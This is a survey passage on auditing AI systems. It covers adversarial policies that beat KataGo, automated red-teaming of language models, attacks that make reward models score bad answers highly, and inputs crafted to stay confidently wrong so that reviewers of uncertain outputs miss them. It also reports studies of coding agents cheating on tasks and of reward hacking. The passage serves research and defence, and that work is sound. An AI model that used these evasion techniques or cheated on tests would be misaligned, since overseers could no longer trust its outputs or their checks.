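Uesato and colleagues searched only among starts that could occur in ordinary use. An opponent in a game can also steer play into positions that would almost never arise otherwise. Wang and colleagues allowed this in their attack on KataGo. They trained a network, called the adversary, solely to win games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position and used it to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to that network's weights. It started against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a harder opponent whenever it won often enough.

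Instead of the ring trick, the first adversary learned to get KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In 250 of these games, KataGo always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its final move, but it won only 1.2% of them. The adversary's own network estimated the adversary's chance at 98.6%, close to the true 98.8%, so a network of this kind can learn to judge such positions correctly. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged these positions because they were so unlike the games it had trained on.

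The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the first adversary lost every game. When they repeated the search against this version, the new adversary learned the ring trick. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After more than 2,300 public games on a Go server, the new adversary ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

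Letting KataGo search longer reduces its losses, but it still loses most games. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo explores possible continuations before each move. Its 97% loss rate was at 4,096 visits. The rate fell to 82% at a million visits and to 72% at 10 million, which take more than an hour per move even on high-end home computers. In five positions from lost games where KataGo could still have won, it chose a losing move every time, even with a billion visits for each position.

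KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning gave little warning that it was being trapped. *Game analysis*, a page on the researchers' website, describes a game in which KataGo put its chance at over 90% by move 9. The adversary spent more than 100 moves surrounding the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved it with moves that even a player with only a few months' experience might have found. After that, the game was lost. In another game, KataGo's estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254, and it kept swinging until the capture at move 273. Such swings could serve as an alarm, but in this game they came only in the last 25 moves. Someone reviewing only KataGo's low-confidence positions would have seen little of the 100 moves in which the adversary set the trap.

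### Other Go programs and another type of network

The attack also works on programs that the adversary never trained against. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which both play above human level. Those rates are notable because even the best human players almost never beat these programs, let alone a 17-kyu player. People adapted the attack better than the adversary did. The Go expert on the team beat both Leela Zero and KataGo at 100,000 visits each, and also beat a top-ranked KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start, a very large advantage. Other players have since reproduced the ring attack against several programs.

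The Go results give mixed support to Uesato and colleagues' assumption about weaker versions. Training first against weak versions of KataGo helped the adversary get started. But an attack learned against an early version did not transfer well to later ones, and the final attack did not work well against that early version. An auditor who tested only weaker versions could have found a real weakness but missed the one in the final version.

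All the programs that lost to the ring attack probably used convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professional players, according to the website's *Vision transformer* page. But the original adversary beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits without retraining, and a retrained one won 78% at 65,536 visits. The convolutional design is therefore not the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program learns only from games against itself and may never be punished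 for this mistake.

### Every defence lost to a new search

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. This stopped the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the hardened May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions, which had at least twice as much of this extra training. They also tested two other defences, the vision transformer and nine rounds of alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it.

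| Defence | Attack | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | New "gift" trick | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
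| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift trick is a separate weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then stop it from recapturing. The other five attacks use rings, with differences a human would consider minor. After nine rounds of practice, KataGo could beat all the first eight adversaries but still hadn't learned a general defense.

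The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained ring attack won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Defending against a known attack took little computing power, and most of the computing power in the nine rounds went into finding new attacks. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks may eventually work. An auditor should repeat the search after every fix, because a system's success against the old attack is little evidence that it will withstand the next one.

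### Automated search on language models

Since about 2022, researchers have used one language model to write test inputs for another and a classifier or a further model to score the replies. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) builds on BLOOM, a tool that takes a short description of an unwanted behaviour, generates scenarios, simulates conversations with the tested model and scores them. BLOOM does not adapt to the model it is testing. *BLOOM-WILT* adds two kinds of optimisation. The auditing program revises its approach using earlier scores, and the method biases the tested model's word choices towards the unwanted behaviour, but only among words the model might plausibly have chosen anyway.

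This found more of the behaviour in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. The models were small, with roughly 3 to 4.5 billion parameters. In the main test, which looked for encouragement of self-harm, the average score was 51% of the maximum when BLOOM kept the best of eight attempts, 66% when the auditing program could also revise its messages, and 100% with both additions. The 66% is closer to what an attacker could achieve, because a user controls only the messages. The 100% reflects what the model might say by chance over many conversations. Plain sampling eventually finds the same behaviour, but needs far more attempts.

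Researchers have also applied importance weighting to language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses it to estimate how often random inputs lead a model to produce a particular rare output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweights them, much as Uesato and colleagues learned from weaker agents. The condition on Q is harder to satisfy for language models. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied small models and outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, methods that search over input text often found no input that produced the output, so they estimated its probability as zero.

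### What a search can miss

A search finds only failures that its goal and starting point allow it to reach. The first search against KataGo found the passing trick but missed the ring weakness. Tseng and colleagues found the gift trick only because they started one adversary from an early stage of its training, before it had learned to attack rings. They think three versions of KataGo looked unusually robust in their nine rounds only because the adversaries had got stuck on poor strategies, and that these versions were no safer than the final one.

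Tests of language models depend just as much on the setup. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents cheated on tasks with no honest solution. They used Petri, a tool in which an auditing language model invents a scenario, the tested model responds and other models score the result from 1 to 10. For one pair of auditing and tested models, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditing model could read records of the tested model's behaviour on a related benchmark. Most of this effect remained when the auditing model saw only the benchmark's abstract. In another pair, giving the auditing model a real codebase for inspiration cut the score from 4.8 to 1.3. The tested models did not change between setups, so a developer who ran only the low-scoring version would have concluded that the model rarely cheats.

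A search that finds no failures proves little, because nobody knows which failures it could have found. Random tests support a stronger conclusion than a search of the same length. If 10,000 random tests produce no failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate in ordinary use is below about 3 in 10,000. *AuditBench* (2026) offers a partial remedy for searches by using models with planted hidden behaviours, so researchers can count how many an auditing program misses. The count is informative about natural failures only if those are about as hard to find as the planted ones. Searching for varied failures also helps. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that looks for many different situations in which an agent fails instead of a single best attack.

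*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small test to the rare behaviours likely to appear in a large deployment. This forecast depends on future requests resembling past ones, while a search depends on its methods resembling an attacker's. The forecast is the better guide to accidents in ordinary use, but an attacker has good reason to send requests unlike past ones.

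Search also requires a way to recognise failures without much human effort. The rules of Go determine the winner, and a simulator can detect a crash, so a program can test millions of attempts without human help. But it takes judgement to decide whether a chatbot's medical advice is dangerous or an essay deserves its high score. Language models can make that judgement, but three of them agreed only moderately in Slater and colleagues' tests. A search that optimises against such a judge may also find the judge's mistakes instead of the system's. If people have to confirm each failure, the auditor can again review only a limited number of candidates and must choose which ones.

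## The case for combining uncertainty with search

An auditor who can review only some candidates could use an uncertainty estimate to guide the search for them. People who favour this combination expect the estimate to reduce the number of tests the search needs. Each test shows whether the system really fails, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the estimate alone. A bad estimate can still steer the search away from a failure.

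Researchers have built such searches around two kinds of uncertainty estimate. Adv-RM looks for outputs on which two models disagree. Bayesian red teaming and ProEval use the auditor's uncertainty about which inputs will make the system fail.

### Adv-RM: disagreement as the target

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents Adv-RM, a method for finding bad answers that a reward model scores highly. Adv-RM uses reinforcement learning to train a small chatbot as an attacker. The attacker writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model under attack gives it a score $R_1$, and a second reward model gives it a score $R_2$. Both scores are standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

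The obvious goal for the attacker is to make the two scores differ as much as possible while keeping $R_1$ above a threshold T. For each prompt, T is the average score that the reward model under attack gives to the original chatbot's answers. But both models might consider an answer excellent and disagree only about how excellent it is. To avoid collecting such answers, the researchers gave the attacker this reward instead:

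$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T, \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The constant C makes every answer below the threshold earn less than any answer above it. The weight λ was between 8 and 12, so the attacker gains far more from lowering $R_2$ than from raising $R_1$. If T is 0 and λ is 10, an answer with scores of 4 and 2 earns 4 − 20 = −16, while an answer with scores of 1 and −1 earns 1 + 10 = 11. The two scores differ by 2 in both cases, but only the second answer gets a below-average score from the second model.

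A filter then kept an answer only if $R_1$ was above the threshold and $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ was at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. The researchers paired each remaining answer with an ordinary one that the attacked model had scored above average, and labelled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it too. No person labelled any of these pairs, so the labels depend on the assumption that any answer that passes the filter is bad.

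### How well the attack works

A simulated test used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judgement. The two smaller reward models differed only in the random order of their training data. An attack succeeded if the attacked model scored one answer higher and the large model scored the other higher. Adv-RM succeeded on 99% of prompts, compared with 8% for plain over-optimisation, which trains a chatbot against the attacked model for three times the best number of steps. Over-optimisation mostly produced good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting.

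The researchers also attacked three leading reward models of the time and had four people judge 50 pairs of answers per method. They judged Adv-RM successful in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, compared with 18 to 24% for over-optimisation. Each model had a different weakness. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model to answers without punctuation.

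Replacing the human judges with a language model could have hidden many of the successful attacks. People confirmed 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool language-model judges too.

Chatbots trained against reward models that had been retrained on the attacks kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as chatbots trained against ordinary ones. Their best quality rose only slightly in the simulated test, so the main benefit was protection against reward hacking. The method used 672 GPU-hours instead of 224, because each of the two rounds required training another attacker and another reward model. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the chatbot worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety among the attacks.

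After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. This is weak evidence that the final reward model would withstand a different kind of search, because in Go, defences that stopped one attack failed against the next.

### Disagreement or a second opinion?

The researchers' tests of Adv-RM suggest that plain disagreement contributes rather little to the method's success, so Adv-RM is weaker evidence for disagreement as a guide than it looks. They removed parts of the method and applied a stricter standard, counting a success only when the large model scored the answer at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded 93% of the time. Success fell to 73% without the filter and to 16% with equal weights on the two reward models. Even if the run with equal weights also lacked the filter, the change in weights lowered success by 57 percentage points.

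With equal weights, the attacker's reward is the gap between the two scores. So the method needs a second model that rates the answer as bad, not just one that gives it a different score. Without the threshold, success fell to zero, probably because the attacker could earn a high reward with answers that both models rated terrible.

The same question arises about the paper's best-known finding. Bukharin and colleagues found that the correlation between "uncertainty" and quality, as scored by the large model, was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on answers from the attacker. They conclude that high uncertainty is a useful sign of bad quality, but that uncertainty is of little use for judging ordinary answers.

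It is unclear which uncertainty they measured. The paper first defines the symbol U as the standard deviation of the reward models' scores, then reuses it for $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, and reports the correlations for U immediately afterwards. Taken literally, they are correlations for $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, which already contains a second opinion on quality. A short calculation makes this doubtful for the ordinary answers. Suppose the two scores have equal variance, the same correlation ρ with quality, and a correlation r with each other. The correlation of $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ with quality is then

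$$\frac{(1-\lambda)\,\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2-2\lambda r}}.$$

For λ = 10 and any r from 0 to 1, this lies between −0.9ρ and −ρ. A result of −0.05 would therefore mean that each reward model's score correlated with quality at only about 0.05. That is hard to believe, because both models learned from the large model's preferences. With λ = 1 the formula gives zero, so the −0.05 looks more like a result for plain disagreement.

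The correlation of −0.70 is less impressive than it looks under either definition. The attacker had learned to keep $R_1$ above the threshold and push $R_2$ as low as possible, so differences in $R_2$ probably account for most of the variation in both measures. The correlation mainly shows that the second model can give low scores to many of the bad answers that the first scores highly.

The −0.05 may matter more to an auditor. If it does refer to plain disagreement, reviewing the ordinary answers on which these two reward models disagree most would be little better than reviewing answers at random. Bukharin and colleagues also take it as a reason not to lower a chatbot's reward wherever reward models disagree, since the penalty would add noise for ordinary answers. Coste and colleagues had found that such a penalty helped, but they tested it under heavy optimisation, which tends to produce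 unusual answers.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss shared errors, meaning bad answers that all the reward models score highly. The 99% is the share of prompts on which the attack succeeded, so it doesn't count these misses. Nobody knows what share of the reward model's weaknesses the attacker found.

Other searches don't use a second reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, instead infer an answer's quality from how it was generated. They take a chatbot trained to give good answers and, at each step, choose from its most likely next words the ones that lower the reward model's score. This usually produces a good answer with an undeservedly low score, a type of error that Adv-RM's threshold excludes. To find bad answers with high scores, they use a chatbot trained on flipped preferences and choose the likely words that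 raise the score.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that a search guided only by the attacked model's score also succeeds against top reward models more than 90% of the time, while random text almost always fails. Gibberish is easy to recognise as bad, so this search needs no separate check that the text it finds is bad. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) again uses one model to look for weaknesses, but trains another to recognise the answers the first one finds from the reward model's internal activity.

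### Using the auditor's own uncertainty

Auditors can also use their own uncertainty to guide a search, as in the runway tests by Moss and colleagues. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that the results for any set of inputs jointly follow a bell curve and that similar inputs tend to have similar results.

The simplest case has one completed test and no measurement noise. Before the test, the auditor expects every input to get a failure score of m, give or take a standard deviation of s. The tested input then gets a score of y. For another input whose score has a correlation of ρ with the tested one, the new prediction is

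$$\text{mean} = m + \rho\,(y-m), \qquad \text{standard deviation} = s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

Once the auditor has fixed a measure of similarity between inputs, the standard deviation depends only on which inputs were tested, not on the results y. It also doesn't depend on the tested system's confidence, so errors made with high confidence are in principle no harder to find than those made with low confidence.

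Suppose a score above 0 counts as a failure, m is −0.5, s is 0.5, and the first test fails with a score of 0.5. The auditor can choose among three more inputs.

| Correlation with the known failure | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Variance | Expected improvement over 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.048 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.50 | 0.248 | 0.06 |

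An auditor who looks only at uncertainty tests the third input, which has the largest variance. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) describes this rule and a variant that picks the test expected to most reduce the average variance over all inputs. Both are sensible for the paper's purpose of mapping what a model can do. But neither favours inputs on which the model is likely to fail, so an auditor looking for failures would waste many tests.

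The last column shows a common compromise, expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the score will exceed a reference value, counting any shortfall as zero. The third input gets 0.06 although its predicted score is well below 0, because the prediction is uncertain enough that the input might still fail. The first input has the highest value, but testing it would teach the auditor almost nothing because it is nearly a copy of the known failure.

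### Bayesian red teaming

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses expected improvement to find messages that make a chatbot reply offensively. The method starts with a large pool of messages and sends the chatbot a few at random. A classifier scores each reply from −1 to 1, with scores above 0 counting as offensive. The method then fits a Gaussian process to the scores, using a language model's numerical representation of each message to measure similarity. It sends the messages with the highest expected improvement, adds their scores to the data, and repeats.

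Expected improvement normally uses the best score so far as its reference. Lee and colleagues cap the reference at 0, so that one extremely offensive reply doesn't leave all later failures with almost no expected improvement. As the table shows, this cap lets near-copies of a known failure score well. So they subtract a penalty for wording that overlaps with the failures already found, and adjust its weight according to how varied those failures are. Another version of the method also edits messages by replacing a few words, using a second Gaussian process to choose the edits.

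The next table shows what percentage of 20,000 messages made BlenderBot, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters, reply offensively. Both Bayesian versions also used a classifier's rating of how offensive each message was.

| Source of messages | Random | Most offensive messages | Bayesian, choosing | Bayesian, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Bloom | 0.8 | 7.8 | 12.4 | 41.2 |
| Written by OPT-66B | 4.2 | 41.5 | 52.5 | 72.3 |
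| ConvAI2 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 45.0 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 40.2 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 66.4 |

Bayesian red teaming easily beats random choice. Sending the most offensive messages in the pool does nearly as well as the version that chooses messages without editing them, and on three of the five sources the difference is less than one percentage point. The large gains come from editing messages, which extends the search beyond the original pool. Editing also beat methods in which a language model wrote new messages, even though those methods had access to the chatbot's replies to the entire pool.

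These comparisons show that it helps to learn from earlier tests and to edit messages, but they don't show how much the uncertainty term adds, because none of them includes a version of the method that uses only the predicted score.

Lee and colleagues warn that the classifier makes mistakes, so some of the failures may be false. They suggest raising the threshold for a failure or having people score some of the replies.

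### ProEval and what it borrows from earlier tests

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, use a rule that avoids near-copies without a separate penalty. If μ(x) is the predicted failure score of input x, σ(x) its standard deviation and t the threshold for a failure, ProEval picks

$$\text{the } x \text{ with the largest } \sigma^2(x) \text{ among inputs with } \mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x) \ge t.$$

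With β = 0, this means the most uncertain input with at least an even chance of failing. In the three-input example, that is the second input, because the third is more uncertain but will probably pass, and the first will almost certainly fail but testing it would reveal little.

ProEval tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 questions per run. When ProEval chose questions from an existing pool, Gemini failed 48% of the yes-or-no reasoning questions and 30% of the school maths problems, compared with 17% and 7% with random choice. The failures ProEval found were slightly less varied than those found by random choice.

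ProEval can also give the chosen questions to a second language model as examples for writing harder ones. This produced failure rates of 40% and 28%, compared with 22% and 6% when the examples were chosen at random. Only the choice of examples differed, so this is the best evidence here that a Gaussian process improves a search, but it doesn't separate the effect of uncertainty from that of predicted failure. Another version uses a bandit algorithm to vary the subject matter, balancing topics that have produced failures against topics it has rarely tried. Lakkaraju and colleagues had earlier used a bandit method to look for confident errors.

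The language model that wrote the new questions also supplied the answers used to grade them. People checked 80 of those answers and found eight wrong. On five of those eight questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer, so the test counted these failures as successes. Huang and colleagues conclude that their failure rates are underestimates. A search can therefore reach a real failure but record it as a success, if the system and its judge make the same error.

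ProEval reports finding failures at about two to five times the rate of competing methods. Its headline result, that it needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples, applies to estimating a model's average error rate to within one percentage point, not to finding failures.

The larger saving depends on earlier evaluations. If other models have already answered the same questions, ProEval calculates which questions those models tended to get right or wrong together. One answer from the new model then helps predict whether it will get many other questions right. One or two answers are often enough to estimate its average score, but only because most of the information comes from the older models.

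This has a serious drawback for an auditor. If every earlier model answered a question correctly, the question's calculated variance and predicted failure score are both zero. ProEval then predicts with certainty that the new model will also answer it correctly, and no result on any other question can change that prediction, so a failure that is new to this model would go unnoticed. The failure searches described above avoid this problem because they measured similarity from the text of the questions, but they still depend on failures occurring among similar questions.

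Borrowed results can also mislead when the earlier models are too different from the new one. Huang and colleagues found that poorly matched models could increase the error of the estimate up to a hundredfold. ProEval therefore groups models by their past results, uses only those in the new model's group, and gives no estimate if the group has fewer than three. The paper also proves a bound on the error, but the bound is informative only if earlier models outnumber the test questions. The experiments did not meet this condition, since they had 16 models and between 700 and 2,000 questions per benchmark.

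A new benchmark has no earlier answers to reuse, so ProEval has to rely on similarity between texts. After testing 1% of the questions, the simplest version of this approach beat random sampling on six of nine benchmarks. But on DICES, a set of conversations that people rated for safety, its estimate of the error rate was off by 26 percentage points, while random sampling was off by 10.

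## Whether single models are uncertain where they fail

The case for reviewing uncertain outputs assumes that a model tends to be more uncertain where it fails. The Go program KataGo was not more uncertain where it failed, but one program is weak evidence about other systems. Researchers have tested the assumption on image classifiers since about 2017 and more recently on language models.

### Early hopes for Bayesian classifiers

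Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, trained four kinds of Bayesian neural network to read handwritten digits, then altered the digits to cause mistakes. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For each pixel, it works out whether a lighter or darker shade would lower the probability of the right digit, then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

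$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,[-\ln \bar p(\text{right digit} \mid x)]\big),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability over 100 samples of the network's parameters.

As ε grew, accuracy fell quickly and uncertainty rose. This happened in all four networks and with three uncertainty estimates, including the measure I from earlier. Random noise had a similar effect, so the researchers concluded that the networks treated attacked images as unlike their training data. They proposed using uncertainty to detect attacks, but they should have been worried that one of the networks was very confident about some images of pure noise, much as dropout networks are in the holes that Gal and Smith found.

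FGSM only tries to change the label. An attacker who knows that a person reviews the uncertain cases will also try to keep the uncertainty low. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, added that aim. They looked for the smallest change δ that makes a classifier give the wrong class while meeting two conditions:

$$\text{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95, \qquad \text{uncertainty}(x+\delta) \le \text{uncertainty}(x).$$

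They ran this search on a Gaussian process classifier because the uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network changes abruptly between similar inputs, which makes it hard to search. The tasks were to recognise spam and to tell apart two digits or two types of clothing. The search succeeded on every input, although the confidence often stopped just short of the target, at about 0.948. Almost all the altered images still looked like the originals. Keeping the uncertainty low as well required changes barely larger than those needed for a confident mistake alone.

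Grosse and colleagues then gave the same altered inputs to a Bayesian neural network. It was often confident when it was wrong and sometimes unsure when it was right. A reviewer who checked only the uncertain cases would have missed many of the errors and looked at some correct answers.

### Why the early result did not hold up

*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) found that an attacker may not even need to target the uncertainty. The paper's main attack takes 40 small steps and recalculates the direction at each one, whereas FGSM takes a single step. A second version then takes another 40 steps to lower the uncertainty. The researchers mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, removed the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images as the share removed went from 0 to 99%.

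If a network gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong, removing images at random scores 50%. A perfect detector scores 87.5%, and one that removes all the clean images first scores 12.5%. These are the results for handwritten digits, in percent:

| Type of Bayesian network | One step (FGSM) | 40 steps | 40 steps, then 40 against uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 87 | 63 | 60 |
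| Dropout | 83 | 25 | 27 |
| Variational, over parameters | 75 | 35 | 20 |
| Variational, over functions | 89 | 39 | 18 |

(The first column isn't strictly comparable with the others, because the one-step attack left some labels right.)

Rawat and colleagues' finding therefore holds for the attack they used, but not for a stronger one. Under the 40-step attack, three of the four networks scored well below 50%, so they were mostly more certain about attacked images than clean ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo stayed above 50% on digits but fell to 41% on images of clothing under the two-stage attack.

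The two-class case shows why an attack that targets only the label can also lower the uncertainty. Suppose the attack pushes the average probability of the right answer down to 1%. The entropy H(0.01) is then only 0.056, compared with a maximum of 0.693, and the mutual information I cannot exceed the entropy. A network that is confidently wrong therefore looks certain by both measures. FGSM takes one large step and probably often lands where the network is wrong but uncertain, while the longer attack continues until the network is confident.

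Feng and colleagues also rechecked a 2018 experiment in which Smith and Gal used dropout to detect attacked photographs of cats and dogs. The code had several errors, including one that converted the network's scores into probabilities twice. After the corrections, uncertainty detected attacks no better than chance. Feng and colleagues didn't recheck Smith and Gal's other paper, which reported the AUROC of 0.77 for an ensemble, so that number still needs an independent check.

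An attacker can also use uncertainty to waste a reviewer's time. Feng and colleagues gave digit classifiers pictures of clothing, which the classifiers would normally have flagged as unfamiliar. After the researchers made small changes to the pictures, most of the classifiers were more certain about the clothing than about real digits. A reviewer who checked the uncertain half would then have looked mostly at digits that the classifier had read correctly.

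These attackers had full access to the network's parameters, which an outsider usually lacks. Grosse and colleagues' results suggest that an outsider could practise on a substitute model instead, at least for small tasks like theirs.

### Wrong answers from models that know the right one

A harmless change of wording can be enough to make a language model give a confident wrong answer, without any optimisation. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (*Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, 2025) and Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (*HACK*, 2025) looked for cases in which a model can answer correctly but gives a wrong answer with high certainty.

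The researchers had the model answer each trivia question six times and counted it as knowing the answer only if all six were right. They then asked the question again with different text in front of it. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, that text was either a child's request for help with a school project or a story, with deliberate spelling mistakes, about students who only need to pass a test. *HACK* added instructions that human annotators rated as neutral, and others that asked for accuracy. For example, Llama 3.1 8B consistently named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but it named the Arctic fox when the prompt also asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

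The researchers measured certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the answer's first token, which is a word or part of a word;
- the gap between the two most likely first tokens;
- semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are.

They then chose the threshold t that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers, by minimising

$$\#\{\text{wrong answers with certainty} > t\} + \#\{\text{right answers with certainty} < t\}.$$

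An answer above the threshold counted as certain, but the threshold could be low. For the base version of Mistral 7B, it was a first-token probability of 0.5.

In *HACK*, models gave wrong answers to 3 to 14% of the questions they knew, and 9 to 43% of those errors were above the certainty threshold. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports a similar share, 10 to 40%. For Mistral 7B with neutral instructions, multiplying the two rates gives high-certainty errors on about 1% of the known questions in one dataset and just under 4% in the other.

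Those shares don't prove that the models are badly calibrated, since even the perfectly calibrated model in the worked example at the start made 23% of its errors at 99% confidence. An auditor should worry more that many of the high-certainty errors are repeatable, because an error that survives a change of wording is easier for an attacker to use. For the instruction-tuned version of Mistral on one dataset, 36% of the high-certainty errors that occurred under either the child's request or the students' story occurred under both. Random sets of the same size, drawn from its errors, overlapped by 8%.

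### Larger models and models trained to follow instructions

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made Mistral more confident when it was wrong. About 20% of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned model's errors had one of at least 0.9. An auditor who flagged answers below the base model's cutoff would miss many more errors after tuning.

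Refitting the cutoff to each model removes part of this difference. With certainty measured by first-token probability, the share of high-certainty errors then rose after tuning from 18 to 22% on one dataset but fell from 40 to 29% on the other. With certainty measured by semantic entropy, it rose on both, from 11 to 23% and from 20 to 31%. So tuning probably makes high-certainty errors more common, but the size of the effect depends on the measure.

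Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters was as certain about its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more certain. All these models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) also found that as models get larger, a larger share of their errors are cases in which the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 20% but produced a wrong one. In most of these cases, the answer starts correctly and then goes wrong, as when a model that should say "Adam Smith" says "Adam Levine". This suggests a flaw in the first-token measure. A model can be rightly sure of "Adam" but much less sure of the surname, so some errors that Simhi and colleagues count as certain may not be. Semantic entropy largely avoids this problem because it compares whole answers. It usually gave a lower share of certain errors for the base Mistral model,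 but not for the tuned one.

### How far mitigations helped

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues tested whether a program could catch these errors and withhold the answers. Methods based on uncertainty missed many of the errors. The weakest method sampled several answers and measured how much they varied. A stricter cutoff would catch more errors but also withhold more correct answers, because models are often uncertain about those too.

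*HACK* scores each method by the share it catches of the errors a model makes with certainty. Prompts that ask the model to reflect on its answer caught the fewest, uncertainty estimates caught more, and probes caught the most. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether the answer is wrong. Training the probe on a larger proportion of these errors improved on existing methods by 1 to 5 percentage points, but it still missed many.

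This comparison is somewhat unfair to uncertainty estimates. The researchers chose errors that the model made with high certainty, so any method that relies on low certainty was bound to struggle with them. The probes' success is more informative because it means that a model's internal activity can contain signs of an error that its output probabilities don't show.

Another experiment in *HACK* supports this. The researchers shifted the model's internal activity in a direction learned from the difference between its right and wrong answers. This corrected 13 to 21% of the errors on questions whose answers the model had learned, but only 5 to 7% on questions whose answers it hadn't. An auditor with access to the model's internals might therefore do better with a probe than with the model's confidence, though commercial vendors rarely give outsiders that access.

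### Guessing is not the same as being confident

Figures from late 2026 seem to show that leading models differ enormously in how well they recognise their own ignorance. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions declined}}.$$

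Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to give the right answer. The lowest rate is 4%, for two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is next with 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort gave the most right answers, 79%, but its rate was roughly 57%. That figure is calculated from its main score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, out of the 21% on which it failed to give the right answer.

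These rates measure willingness to answer, not internal confidence. Declining doesn't change the main score, while answering with confidence p adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. A model should therefore answer whenever p is above 50%. The calibrated model in the earlier example is always 60% confident, so it scores best by answering every question. All its failures are then wrong answers, and its hallucination rate is 100%. A second model with the same confidence, but told to answer only when more than 80% confident, would have a rate of zero.

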